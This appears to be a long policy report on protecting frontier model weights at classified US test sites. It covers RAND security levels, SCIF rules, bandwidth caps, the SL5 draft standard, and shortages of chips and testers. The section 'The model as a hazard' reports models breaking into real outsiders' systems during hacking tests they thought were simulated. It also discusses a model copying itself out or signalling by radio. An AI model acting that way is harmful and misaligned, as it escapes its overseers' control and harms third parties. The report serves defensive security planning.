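| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Each level also protects against the attackers assigned to lower levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the level 5 attacker to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

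RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. A defense against an attack generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were probably feasible only for attackers at levels 4 and 5.

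The scale is least reliable at its highest levels. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states, particularly on leaked signals and large stockpiles of unknown software flaws. Many national security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. A site could therefore take every measure on the level 5 list and still be breached by a method unknown to RAND.

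RAND's levels also cover only theft. A test site has to guard against tampering too, because someone who altered the weights could make a dangerous model look harmless.

### Where leading developers stand

Leading developers don't appear to publish their security levels, so outside estimates are rough. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a determined, highly capable state. He also considered the developers' public commitments weak. Google DeepMind planned only security level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. These commitments were minimums as of 2025, and the companies' actual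 security may be better.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a 2025 report that reached a similar conclusion about states. A former OpenAI researcher told its authors about two weaknesses that would allow such a theft. Staff had reported one of them on the company's internal Slack channels, but nobody had fixed it. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, noted that weights were also sometimes still outside data centers, on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

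RAND reported in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes current best practice as short of level 5. A reasonable guess is that the leading developers are around level 2 or 3, perhaps with some level 4 measures, and that none is close to level 5.

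If a model is easier to steal from its developer than from a test site, strong security at the site may not reduce the overall risk of theft much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign state has a 10% chance each year of stealing the model from the developer and an independent 2% chance of stealing it from the site. Sending the site a copy raises the total risk from 10% to 11.8%, and perfect security there would remove only the extra 1.8 points. Security at the site would matter far more if the developer improved its own security, or if it moved a dangerous model into the site and kept no less-protected copy elsewhere.

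### What a SCIF was built to protect

Governments built SCIFs to stop outsiders from overhearing conversations, reading documents or picking up signals from equipment. A classified cloud adds separate data centers, restricted networks and cleared operators. These measures help protect weights, but a model differs from a collection of secret documents because its value is concentrated in one file. That file is spread unencrypted over many chips whenever the model runs, and the people who maintain those chips don't need to read it.

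Ordinary data center standards are not enough to protect model weights. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used ones and found that they were not designed for AI training. Most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside the building, while the usual tools inspect traffic entering and leaving it. Each server also has a small management computer that lets administrators control it remotely, and an intruder who took over the management network could spread through the whole cluster. The review concerned training, but a site that only runs models has the same management computers and some of the same internal traffic.

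A government standard is at an early stage. In July 2026 NIST and CAISI published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), that compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and recommends basic defenses. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, supply chain and staff to other work. NIST's guidelines don't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree, so even a finished version might not apply to a classified test site.

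The SCIF rules are a fairly good start for the building itself, and Thiergart and colleagues borrow many of them for level 5. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with sound insulation, and windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Under the SCIF rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved locked containers and within 5 minutes if they aren't. A running model can't go into a locked container, so the five-minute rule presumably applies.

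Skilled eavesdroppers can sometimes use a computer's radio signals and changes in its power draw to work out what it is processing. SCIF rules already address this with shielding and filtered power lines. For racks that hold the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues would add shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power, over most radio frequencies. They are unsure whether racks inside a shielded building need that much. RAND's experts also disagreed about how feasible such attacks are, so the enclosures may be necessary, or they may be an expensive defense against a rare attack.

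A government site probably screens its staff better than a private company does. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies use a private version of the government's background form, interview references and rescreen the most trusted staff every 13 months. But they acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against a state, because companies can't use everything that government investigators can. A cleared administrator with full privileges may still be able to copy the weights, so the draft requires two authorized people to be present in the secure area and two to approve any sensitive operation on the weights.

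Confidential computing is a technical way to limit what insiders can do. The chip runs the model in an isolated area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and it proves which software it is running before it receives the decryption key. According to Federal News Network's *The missing component of government AI deployment* (2026), this shuts out even an administrator with every available credential. Irregular, an AI security company that wrote a paper on the method with Anthropic, notes that RAND strongly recommends it for levels 4 and 5 when it is available. It suits a classified cloud because the developer, the agency and the cloud company each have information to keep from the others.

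Current chips don't fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that commercial designs aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. A thief might also get the weights out through a series of operations that each look harmless. To prevent this, chip designers could make the chip check the order of operations, or a site could allow only large, prechecked blocks of operations. The second method doesn't need the chipmaker's help but may make the software harder to run.

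A state could also tamper with chips during manufacture, adding a hidden flaw that could let it bypass all the protections above. Sites can X-ray parts, test samples and check that chips reject unsigned software, but a well-hidden change might pass all of these tests. Putting a chip in a SCIF doesn't make it any more trustworthy, and AI chips have so few suppliers that an agency can't easily choose another.

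### Limiting what can leave

A site can make stealing model weights over a network very slow by limiting the speed of its outgoing connection. This works because the weights are far larger than the answers users need. For example, copying 2 terabytes of weights through a site's only outgoing connection at 1 megabit per second would take about 185 days. A thief who used the whole connection throughout a 30-day test would get about 16% of the file.

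The restriction has to be in the hardware so that an intruder who takes over the software can't lift it. It then works even if nobody notices the theft. In practice, a thief would probably need longer, because using the whole connection would block legitimate answers and somebody would notice.

A test site can use an even slower outlet. A token, the unit in which a model writes, is about four characters of English text, or 32 bits. A model writing 100 tokens per second for each of a dozen testers produces about 38,000 bits per second. An outlet of 50,000 bits per second would be enough for them, and the weights would take ten years to pass through it.

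A thief could shorten these times by compressing the model first. Reducing each of the model's numbers from eight bits to four would shrink the file to 1 terabyte and cut the time from 185 days to 93. Reducing them to two bits would cut it to about 46 days, though the stolen model would probably work noticeably worse. Sites should therefore set the outlet's speed based on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want.

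It is much harder to stop someone from copying the model through its answers. In distillation, a thief collects a large number of answers and trains another model to imitate them. The thief needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. But a billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 gigabytes:

| Speed of the outlet | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed weights (1 terabyte) | A billion tokens of answers (4 gigabytes) |
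|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 32 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 93 days | 9 hours |
| 50 kilobits per second | 10 years | 5 years | 7 days |

A billion tokens is an arbitrary amount, and a thief who wanted only one dangerous skill might need far fewer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a speed limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest removing the model's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy, and sending out only the necessary results. A classified test can send out even less, because the answers only have to reach screens inside the site. If only a short report leaves the building, a thief who intercepts it has very little text for training a copy.

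A speed limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The site still needs searches at the door, a ban on personal devices and encrypted storage. Some secrets are also too small for any speed limit to protect. RAND noted in 2024 that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together.

### RAND's secure inference data center

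RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, proposes a special building that runs finished models and protects them at level 5. RAND would design everything together, from the overall concept down to the circuits, and leave out every feature the building doesn't need. This is stricter than adding more guards and software to an ordinary data center, because each unnecessary feature gives an attacker something else to try.

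The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions. An intruder who takes over the machine that receives questions, for example, should not be able to reach the chips that hold the weights. The design also relies on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Questions would presumably go in through one diode and answers come out through another, so an outsider could never hold the two-way exchange that most hacking depends on. The diode for answers can still carry stolen data out, so its capacity and speed matter.

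RAND would use formal methods for the most critical components and for the protocols that govern messages between partitions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component follows its specification for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs that testers try. The proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is another reason to remove features. But if the specification leaves out radio signals or physical tampering, the proof doesn't cover them.

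These protections make the building awkward to use, because connectivity is limited, the software is fixed and few people can enter. RAND acknowledges that this makes it unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young describe a similar data center that has no networking, works intermittently, tolerates delays and restricts what people can physically bring in. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

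These limits suit some tests better than others. A fixed list of nuclear questions could run overnight as a batch, since the answers aren't urgent. A hacking test is harder because the model needs tools and a practice network, which the site would have to put in a separate partition. The October 2024 memorandum also called for agencies to retrain models, where appropriate, to find out what they could do. Agencies can't do this at a site that only runs finished models, so the developer would have to retrain the model elsewhere and deliver a second set of weights.

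RAND says that its design uses proven technologies and that builders could implement it today. Nevo wrote in 2025 that the country was years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. Both can be right, since RAND's building does much less than a working AI laboratory. But RAND was still recommending detailed design and prototypes in August 2026, and combining proven technologies doesn't always produce a secure facility. Level 5 remains a design goal until somebody builds such a facility and a good team tries and fails to break into it.

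### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort of security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data center companies. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They are mainly concerned with developers whose models are close to automating AI research, so the standard has to accommodate training and experiments as well as running finished models.

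The draft describes two layers of protection. Most researchers work in the outer layer, a network with no connection to the outside world. This network can link several buildings, and each link has at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated systems within the network that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave has to fit in one building and may not connect directly to another enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, and anything too large to send that way has to travel on encrypted drives.

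Only tested and digitally signed software can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. This would frustrate most AI researchers, who like to make small changes to code and see the results immediately. They could still experiment fairly freely in the outer network by sending requests to the model in the enclave. According to the draft, training one model across several distant buildings may also become impossible, because current methods exchange far too much data.

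The first version concentrates on measures that developers have to plan years in advance. A company can't add a continuous shielded barrier to a finished building without rebuilding much of it. Chips take even more planning because their makers have to include the security features before sending the final design to the factory. A developer that decides in 2028 that it needs such chips can't get them in six months unless someone asked for them years earlier. The six-month target therefore covers only the last stage of the work.

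| | RAND's secure inference data center | SL5 Task Force's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Run finished models | Train, study and run models |
| Main barrier around the weights | Separate partitions joined by one-way links | Isolated enclave with a slow outlet, inside an air-gapped network |
| Software | Fixed | Tested and signed in the enclave, more flexible outside it |
| Working limits | Limited connectivity and physical access; unsuitable for general use | No interactive coding near the weights; large transfers by drive; training across distant sites may not work |
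| When it could be ready | Construction possible with existing technology, after design and prototypes | 2028 or 2029, if preparation starts early |

A government site could avoid some of the draft's weaknesses. It has government security clearances instead of private vetting, and it can use encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies the building, and the authors aren't sure that this provides meaningful assurance. The government approves a classified site, though an agency that both runs and approves a site has a similar conflict of interest.

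The draft requires sites to screen all incoming data, including prompts and test questions, for attempts to trick the model, and to quarantine anything suspicious until a person has reviewed it. This would be a problem for red teams, because trying to trick the model is a large part of their job and the screen would stop many of their best questions. A test site would need an exception for its own testers, or reviewers who could clear their prompts quickly. The draft also acknowledges that no known method reliably detects such tricks from a skilled attacker.

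### Are classified systems secure?

In June 2026, the intelligence agencies' exercise with Mythos gave the public some evidence that classified systems are not close to level 5.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, mentioned the exercise at a Senate banking committee hearing on June 11. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks, and he named General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source. Later that month an American official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, in which Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

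The two versions differ a good deal. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker might be able to use, while breaking in means using it successfully. A tester can find many flaws without getting far. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, perhaps loosely, but the official had a reason to play the matter down. The public doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, whether Mythos started with access to them, or how serious the flaws were.

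What the exercise shows depends heavily on the access Mythos started with. If the testers ran it inside the classified networks, it was already past the air gap, the hardest barrier for a foreign hacker. The exercise would then show what could happen after someone plugged in an infected drive or recruited an employee. That is still a concern for a site that holds valuable weights, because RAND expects states to attack air-gapped networks and bribe insiders.

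Even the official's version shows that classification doesn't make a system secure. In 2024, RAND had already listed several American intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The agencies may have fixed the flaws that Mythos found, but other models may find more. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good.

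CSIS makes a related criticism of AI partnerships at the national laboratories. The classified weapons networks are air-gapped, but research teams often prepare data, build models and collaborate with companies on less restricted systems. CSIS argues that as the classified networks get harder to attack, spies have more reason to target the less restricted systems or a partner with weaker security. It cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets.

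The article doesn't identify any case of weights stolen through a laboratory, and it supports the partnerships as long as they are secure. Still, its argument applies to testing, where a copy of the model may pass through the machine that packages it, the machine that scans it and a store of backups. Each needs the same protection as the chips that run the model. CSIS also warns that an attempt to steal commercial AI secrets from a weapons laboratory could look like spying on nuclear systems. This might deter some thieves, but it could lead the United States to overreact to an ordinary theft.

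### The model as a hazard

Most of these defenses assume that the attacker is a person. A model that is good at hacking could also cause damage during a test or try to copy itself out of the site. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, though their first draft relies only on measures designed for human attackers. The speed limit works equally well whether a spy or the model is sending out the weights. The shielding may also help, because an advanced model could in principle send a radio signal by varying the work its chips do.

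Anthropic's September 2026 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes hacking tests that people had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

An air gap would have prevented the harm to outsiders. Without a cable or wireless link to the internet, the models could not have reached the outsiders' systems, however they interpreted their surroundings. A wrong software setting can open a connection that a firewall was supposed to block, but it can't create a physical link. Someone could still plug in the wrong cable, so a site should check for a connection before each test rather than rely on the network diagram.

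A model inside an air-gapped classified site could still attack other machines on its network, and those may hold secrets far more valuable than anything on an ordinary company's servers. Hacking tests therefore need a separate practice network with no link to the site's working systems. The site should also be able to cut power to that network quickly and restore it from clean copies. These precautions are especially important when testers have removed the model's safeguards.

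### Copies the government might keep

A developer also has to consider whether the government will keep the weights after a test. An agency might want to run the model for free, study how the developer built it, or use it for hacking operations the developer never agreed to.

A contract can forbid all of this and set a date for deleting the weights. It works best when the agency wants the developer's next model and would lose access to it by breaking the contract. It works less well when the developer never learns of a breach, and breaches are very hard to detect at an air-gapped site. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that a developer has no technical way to enforce a contract once the weights leave its data center.

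The standard she describes, the Weight Custody Manifest, tries to provide one. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form and keeps control of the key:

1. When a site starts the model, the protected program asks a key server for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The machine's processor, and the AI chip if the developer requires it, sign a report that ties the challenge to the exact software running.
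3. The key server checks the signatures, that the report is fresh and that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the server sends a decryption key that only that program can open.

If the conditions change, the developer can refuse to release the key next time. In principle, it can therefore approve a set of tests for 30 days and prevent any later use. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses made-up hardware evidence, and its 91 automated checks skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips, so passing them is weak evidence about any particular machine.

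An air gap makes this arrangement harder because the site can't connect to the developer's key server. The developer could put the server inside the site and have a cleared employee control it, or split the key so that the agency and the employee each hold half. Both methods require the agency to let the developer's employee stay involved. They also give the developer some say over the tests, since testers who wanted to retrain the model would need the developer to approve different software.

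A determined government could probably defeat this encryption anyway. It has the machine in its own building, some of the best hardware specialists in the world and as much time as it likes. If those specialists extract a signing key from a chip, they can forge a report that the key server will accept. This kind of encryption therefore protects better against a curious administrator, a carelessly made backup or a thief with a stolen drive than against the agency that owns the site.

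Deletion checks have a similar weakness, because no inspection of known machines can prove that there isn't another copy of the weights somewhere else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, proposes a system for parties that don't trust each other. It would record what AI hardware runs, check a random sample of the records on other machines and wipe the hardware's memory. At a test site, this could give a developer good evidence that the known machines ran only the agreed tests and no longer held the weights. The records would contain classified questions, so a cleared employee would have to inspect them.

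A developer's best protection is to make the weights difficult to copy from the start, by keeping every stored copy encrypted and having its own cleared employee present from installation to deletion. A firm deletion date also makes the slow outbound connection more useful, because it limits how long a thief has to send data out. If the agency keeps a 2-terabyte model for a year, a thief could copy it out almost twice over a 1-megabit-per-second connection.

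## The classified computing and staff available now

To test a new model inside a classified site, a government needs chips that can run it and people with security clearances who know how to test it. In May 2026, American officials disclosed that the intelligence agencies were short of such chips. The agencies probably also have too few testers, but nobody has published a count.

### Where frontier models have run

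These are the best-documented cases of a frontier model running on a classified American network:

| Site | Owner of the machines | Chips | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret cloud used by the Energy Department | Amazon | Not public | Claude 3 Sonnet, later Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From April 2024 |
| Venado, at Los Alamos | Federal government | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | OpenAI's o3 | By August 2025 |
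| Pentagon's classified systems | Not public; at least partly cloud companies | Not public | Claude, then other companies' models | Claude mostly gone by September 2026 |
| NSA systems | Not public; perhaps Amazon | Not public; probably older than Grace Blackwell | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | By April 2026 |

The NSA row is partly inferred. Officials described the agency's use of Mythos as a way around a shortage of chips for classified work. That implies the model runs on a classified network, but neither the NSA nor Anthropic has said where it runs.

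The list is incomplete. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, but it has not published which sites run them. Its May agreements with eight AI companies don't show which models are in use.

Venado is the only site in the table with a public chip count, and even there outsiders don't know how many of the chips run o3 and how many run physics simulations. For the other sites, the public can't tell whether an agency has fifty suitable chips or fifty thousand. Outsiders also don't know how long testers have to wait for chips, or whether the sites keep old models to compare with new ones.

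### The shortage disclosed in May 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that use classified clouds didn't have enough Grace Blackwell chips, which hampered both testing and use of the newest versions of ChatGPT. Grace Blackwell is Nvidia's combination of an ordinary processor (Grace) with its Blackwell AI chips. New models needed far more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier.

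"Need" may be slightly too strong here. Venado's older chips together have enough memory to hold more than a hundred copies of a model with 2 trillion parameters, so memory alone is unlikely to be the obstacle at a large site. But Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell in racks that connect 72 AI chips closely enough to work almost as one, and a developer that builds its software around such racks may have no version that runs acceptably on anything else. OpenAI could perhaps write one, but that would take engineers away from commercial work, and the model might run so slowly that a month of testing would cover very little.

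The agencies had two ways around the shortage. They could use ordinary commercial data centers for some problems, at the risk of exposing classified information, or they could use a model that runs on the chips they already had, as the NSA did with Mythos. With the second option, the government's hardware partly determines which company's model gets a classified test. Mythos may well have been the most important model to examine that spring, but the next dangerous model might not run on the agencies' machines.

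The evidence for the shortage comes from current and former officials whom the article did not name. A White House spokesman refused to discuss it and complained about "selectively sourced, unverified claims". But he didn't deny the shortage, and the administration was already looking for money to fix it.

### The money

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for data centers that can support Grace Blackwell chips, but Congress also had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. Experts expected the agencies to need even more later.

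More than six months afterward, there is no public sign that Congress has approved or refused the $9 billion. That is weak evidence of inaction, because Congress settles most intelligence spending in classified documents. But the bills that would normally include the money have moved slowly.

The annual defense bill also funds the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The fiscal year began on October 1, but on November 15 the committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee markup. The government has been running on a stopgap law, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend to March 19, 2027.

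Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and keep the Pentagon from starting new programs. Congress can make exceptions, such as the one in the December amendment of about $22 billion for submarines and aircraft carriers. Congress could do the same for chips, possibly without the public noticing.

Congress has been more active on policy. The House Intelligence Committee approved a 2027 authorization bill that prioritizes AI, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). An intelligence authorization act is also part of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose text has the same December date as the stopgap amendment. But authorization acts set rules and spending limits, and agencies can't buy chips until an appropriation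 provides the money.

Equipment can take a long time to arrive even after Congress approves the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of a large one-time package of defense money almost a year after Congress passed it. The package paid for many things besides computing, and chips may be quicker to buy than ships, but constructing buildings for the chips takes longer than buying them.

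### Why an ordinary data center won't do

A government short of chips can't just take over a data center from a company such as CoreWeave, because a modern commercial data center has the right power and cooling but not the right security for classified work. Older classified data centers are secure enough but lack the power and cooling that modern chips need.

In a commercial AI cloud, many customers share large regions and connect to their machines over the public internet. To convert part of one to classified use, the owner would have to move the other customers out, disconnect it from the internet, and replace the people who have access to the machines with cleared staff. The Next Web adds that auditing and controls on the models must be built into the system from the start. The building would also need the barriers, alarms and protected power lines of a SCIF, some of which are hard to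 add once the walls are up. The government could accredit the facility only after these changes. The chips might also need inspection, since nobody was guarding them against foreign intelligence services while they served ordinary customers.

An older classified data center already has walls, guards and accreditation. But one rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, while racks in many older buildings draw about 10. Fans can't remove that much heat from one rack, so the building needs pipes to carry liquid to the chips, new electrical equipment and perhaps a larger connection to the grid. Construction workers inside an accredited building need clearances or escorts, which slows the work. The government may also have to accredit the building again after the changes.

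Constructing a new building that meets both sets of requirements is often easier, but a large data center usually takes a year or more to build. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that even with immediate funding, Amazon and the other providers would need significant time to build classified data centers for Grace Blackwell chips.

### How long approvals take

The government doesn't appear to publish average times for building or accrediting a SCIF. The times probably vary too much for an average to be very useful, since a SCIF can be a small room in an existing secure office or an entire data center.

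Much of the available information about clearances is old. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) heard that after 2014 the backlog of investigations grew to as many as 750,000 cases, and that a Top Secret clearance then took about two years on average. By the time of the hearing, the backlog was steady at about 200,000. If investigators were still finishing cases at the earlier rate, that backlog would imply a wait of six to seven months. This estimate is rough because the backlog covers every level of clearance, and Top Secret investigations take longer than most. The committee also heard that the new computer system meant to speed up the process was in serious trouble.

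A few cases suggest how long the other steps take. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a facility clearance, which lets a company hold classified work. Almost seven months passed between Los Alamos announcing its agreement with OpenAI and reporting that o3 was running on a classified network, even though the lab already had the chips, the building and thousands of cleared staff. ChatGPT took 203 days to reach an unclassified Pentagon platform.

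Some of these steps can overlap, as when an agency investigates new staff while a contractor pours concrete. But each of these waits is several times longer than the 30 days for which a developer may lend the government an unreleased model. The government can therefore use only the computing and staff it had before the model arrived.

### What is planned and what works

In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud. It said it would start building in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions. That is enough power for about 10,000 Grace Blackwell racks, or some 700,000 AI chips, which is far more than any test would use. But Amazon hasn't said how much of the capacity will be in the Top Secret region, and little of it can have been ready by late 2026.

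The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centers and wider use of classified computing. Its recommendations were worded as things agencies "should" do and were not legally binding, as the think tank IFP points out, and the plan provided no chips.

In the same month, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina, Paducah in Kentucky and the Idaho National Laboratory. These sites have land and, in some cases, good access to power. A private data center on federal land still needs the same changes as any other before it can hold classified information, though the location might make it easier to guard the center and to hire cleared workers who already live nearby. A House defense bill would require scrutiny of data centers that companies propose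 to build on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

According to CSIS, the federal government has also given the national laboratories $150 million through 2026 to build AI models for science with private companies. This may leave the laboratories with more AI experts and better data, both of which would help testers, but the money is not for testing.

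| Project | Announced | Known to be working in late 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the intelligence agencies | $9 billion request; $800 million moved sooner | Unknown | Using and testing models |
| Amazon's government cloud expansion | $50 billion, across secret and unclassified regions | Unknown | General government computing |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Classified cloud and practice networks | Nothing; main contracts unsigned in July | Commercial service for agencies |
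| Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos | Two new supercomputers | Neither known to be running a frontier model | Weapons work and other science |
| Energy Department land | Four sites for private data centers | No classified capacity known | Commercial AI |
| National security AI test range | June 2026 presidential memorandum, if Congress pays | Unknown | Testing |

Most of the funding and buildings in the table are still only planned. The $800 million is the most likely to have produced something by now, because it didn't have to wait for a new appropriation. But an agency that ordered chips in June may still have had nowhere to install them by December.

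### Who gets the chips

Of these projects, only the test range is mainly for testing, and it depends on money that Congress may not provide. The NNSA also uses its testers' classified computers for other work, and no agency appears to have said publicly that it reserves a set number of modern chips for testing AI models.

A site with many chips may still have too few free for a test. Suppose a site has 200 suitable chips, and analysts' daily work occupies 90% of them. The other 20 could barely hold one copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model, with no room for long problems or several testers at once. If the test needed 80 chips, the analysts would have to give up 60. A senior official could order this, but the decision would be hard if the analysts were supporting a war, and the officials who run the site may not be the ones who want the test.

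The agencies are short of chips, and idle chips lose value quickly, which is a good argument against keeping some idle for tests that happen only a few times a year. It would probably be better to let analysts use all the chips if testers can claim a fixed share within a day. This would need a written agreement in advance and some practice, because switching models on a classified system is slow.

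In 2026, the pressure was mostly to put AI models into daily use. After Mythos appeared in April, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command (the military's hacking and cyber defense force), set up a task force to speed up the use of AI models on their most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force must assess whether each model is safe to install, which overlaps in part with testing what the model can do. It could also leave behind approved systems that make the next model much quicker to load. But while specialists are getting a model into service, they are unavailable to test how dangerous it is.

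### CAISI's budget

CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests models under voluntary agreements, works on a much smaller scale. Published figures for its budget range from $10 million to $15 million, mainly because they count different things. ABC News gives $10 million a year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), which contains official figures from CAISI's parent agency, gives $11 million. IFP gets $15 million for fiscal 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan that the center received over two years from a federal technology fund.

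The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it has presumably run out. Unless the center has found other money, the stopgap law leaves it with $10 million or $11 million, about a third less than it had in the summer.

Before Mythos, the administration asked for $28 million for the center for 2027. IFP considers that roughly enough for a limited version that runs basic tests and covers the main risks. It estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it.

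Congress is offering less than the administration wants. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). House rules limited the amount to $20 million because a bill can't exceed a ceiling that the appropriations committee sets, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Some members wanted more but couldn't offer their amendments. An earlier discussion draft would have authorized $100 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), which would fund the center, was still a committee draft in mid-November.

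Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer writes that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two estimates start from different figures for CAISI, but both imply that the British institute gets between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their latest models credited the British institute with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This fits the difference in resources, though CAISI may have reported flaws to the companies privately.

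### How many people can test

CAISI does not publish its headcount. IFP's cost estimates allow a rough guess. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, with 10% on top for other overhead, and then another 10% for contractors and 8% for computing:

| Annual budget | Staff it could pay for | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| $11 million (base budget) | About 24 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million (with the loan) | About 33 | $1.0 million |
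| $20 million (House ceiling) | About 44 | $1.4 million |
| $28 million (administration's request) | About 62 | $1.9 million |
| $84 million (IFP's estimate of full need) | About 185 | $5.7 million |

The real number could be higher if many staff are junior or other agencies pay for some of them. Transformer writes that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff.

The center's six teams were all small at the end of September, and none was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's new name. The teams cover hacking, chemical and biological risks, the security of AI agents, general assessments of frontier models, practical uses of AI, and partnerships. If the center has about thirty people, each team averages about five, and the White House's plan to move three senior officials out would remove about a tenth of the staff.

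The center's staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer reports that observers consider its technical talent among the best in Washington. Keeping such people may be difficult. In April the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the center as well. The government's pay scale caps ordinary federal scientists at about $195,000, far less than a leading AI company would pay, though agencies can exceed the cap for some senior researchers.

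A classified test needs evaluators who also hold the right clearances, and neither CAISI nor any other agency appears to have published how many do. Every CAISI employee must be a US citizen, which makes it easier to get a clearance but doesn't mean any employee has one.

The closest public figure is for the TRAINS Taskforce, through which other agencies lend CAISI their experts. According to NIST, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies in May 2026, including the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. That could mean a dozen people who meet once a month or several hundred who work on tests full time. The smaller group is probably closer to the truth, because the members have other jobs.

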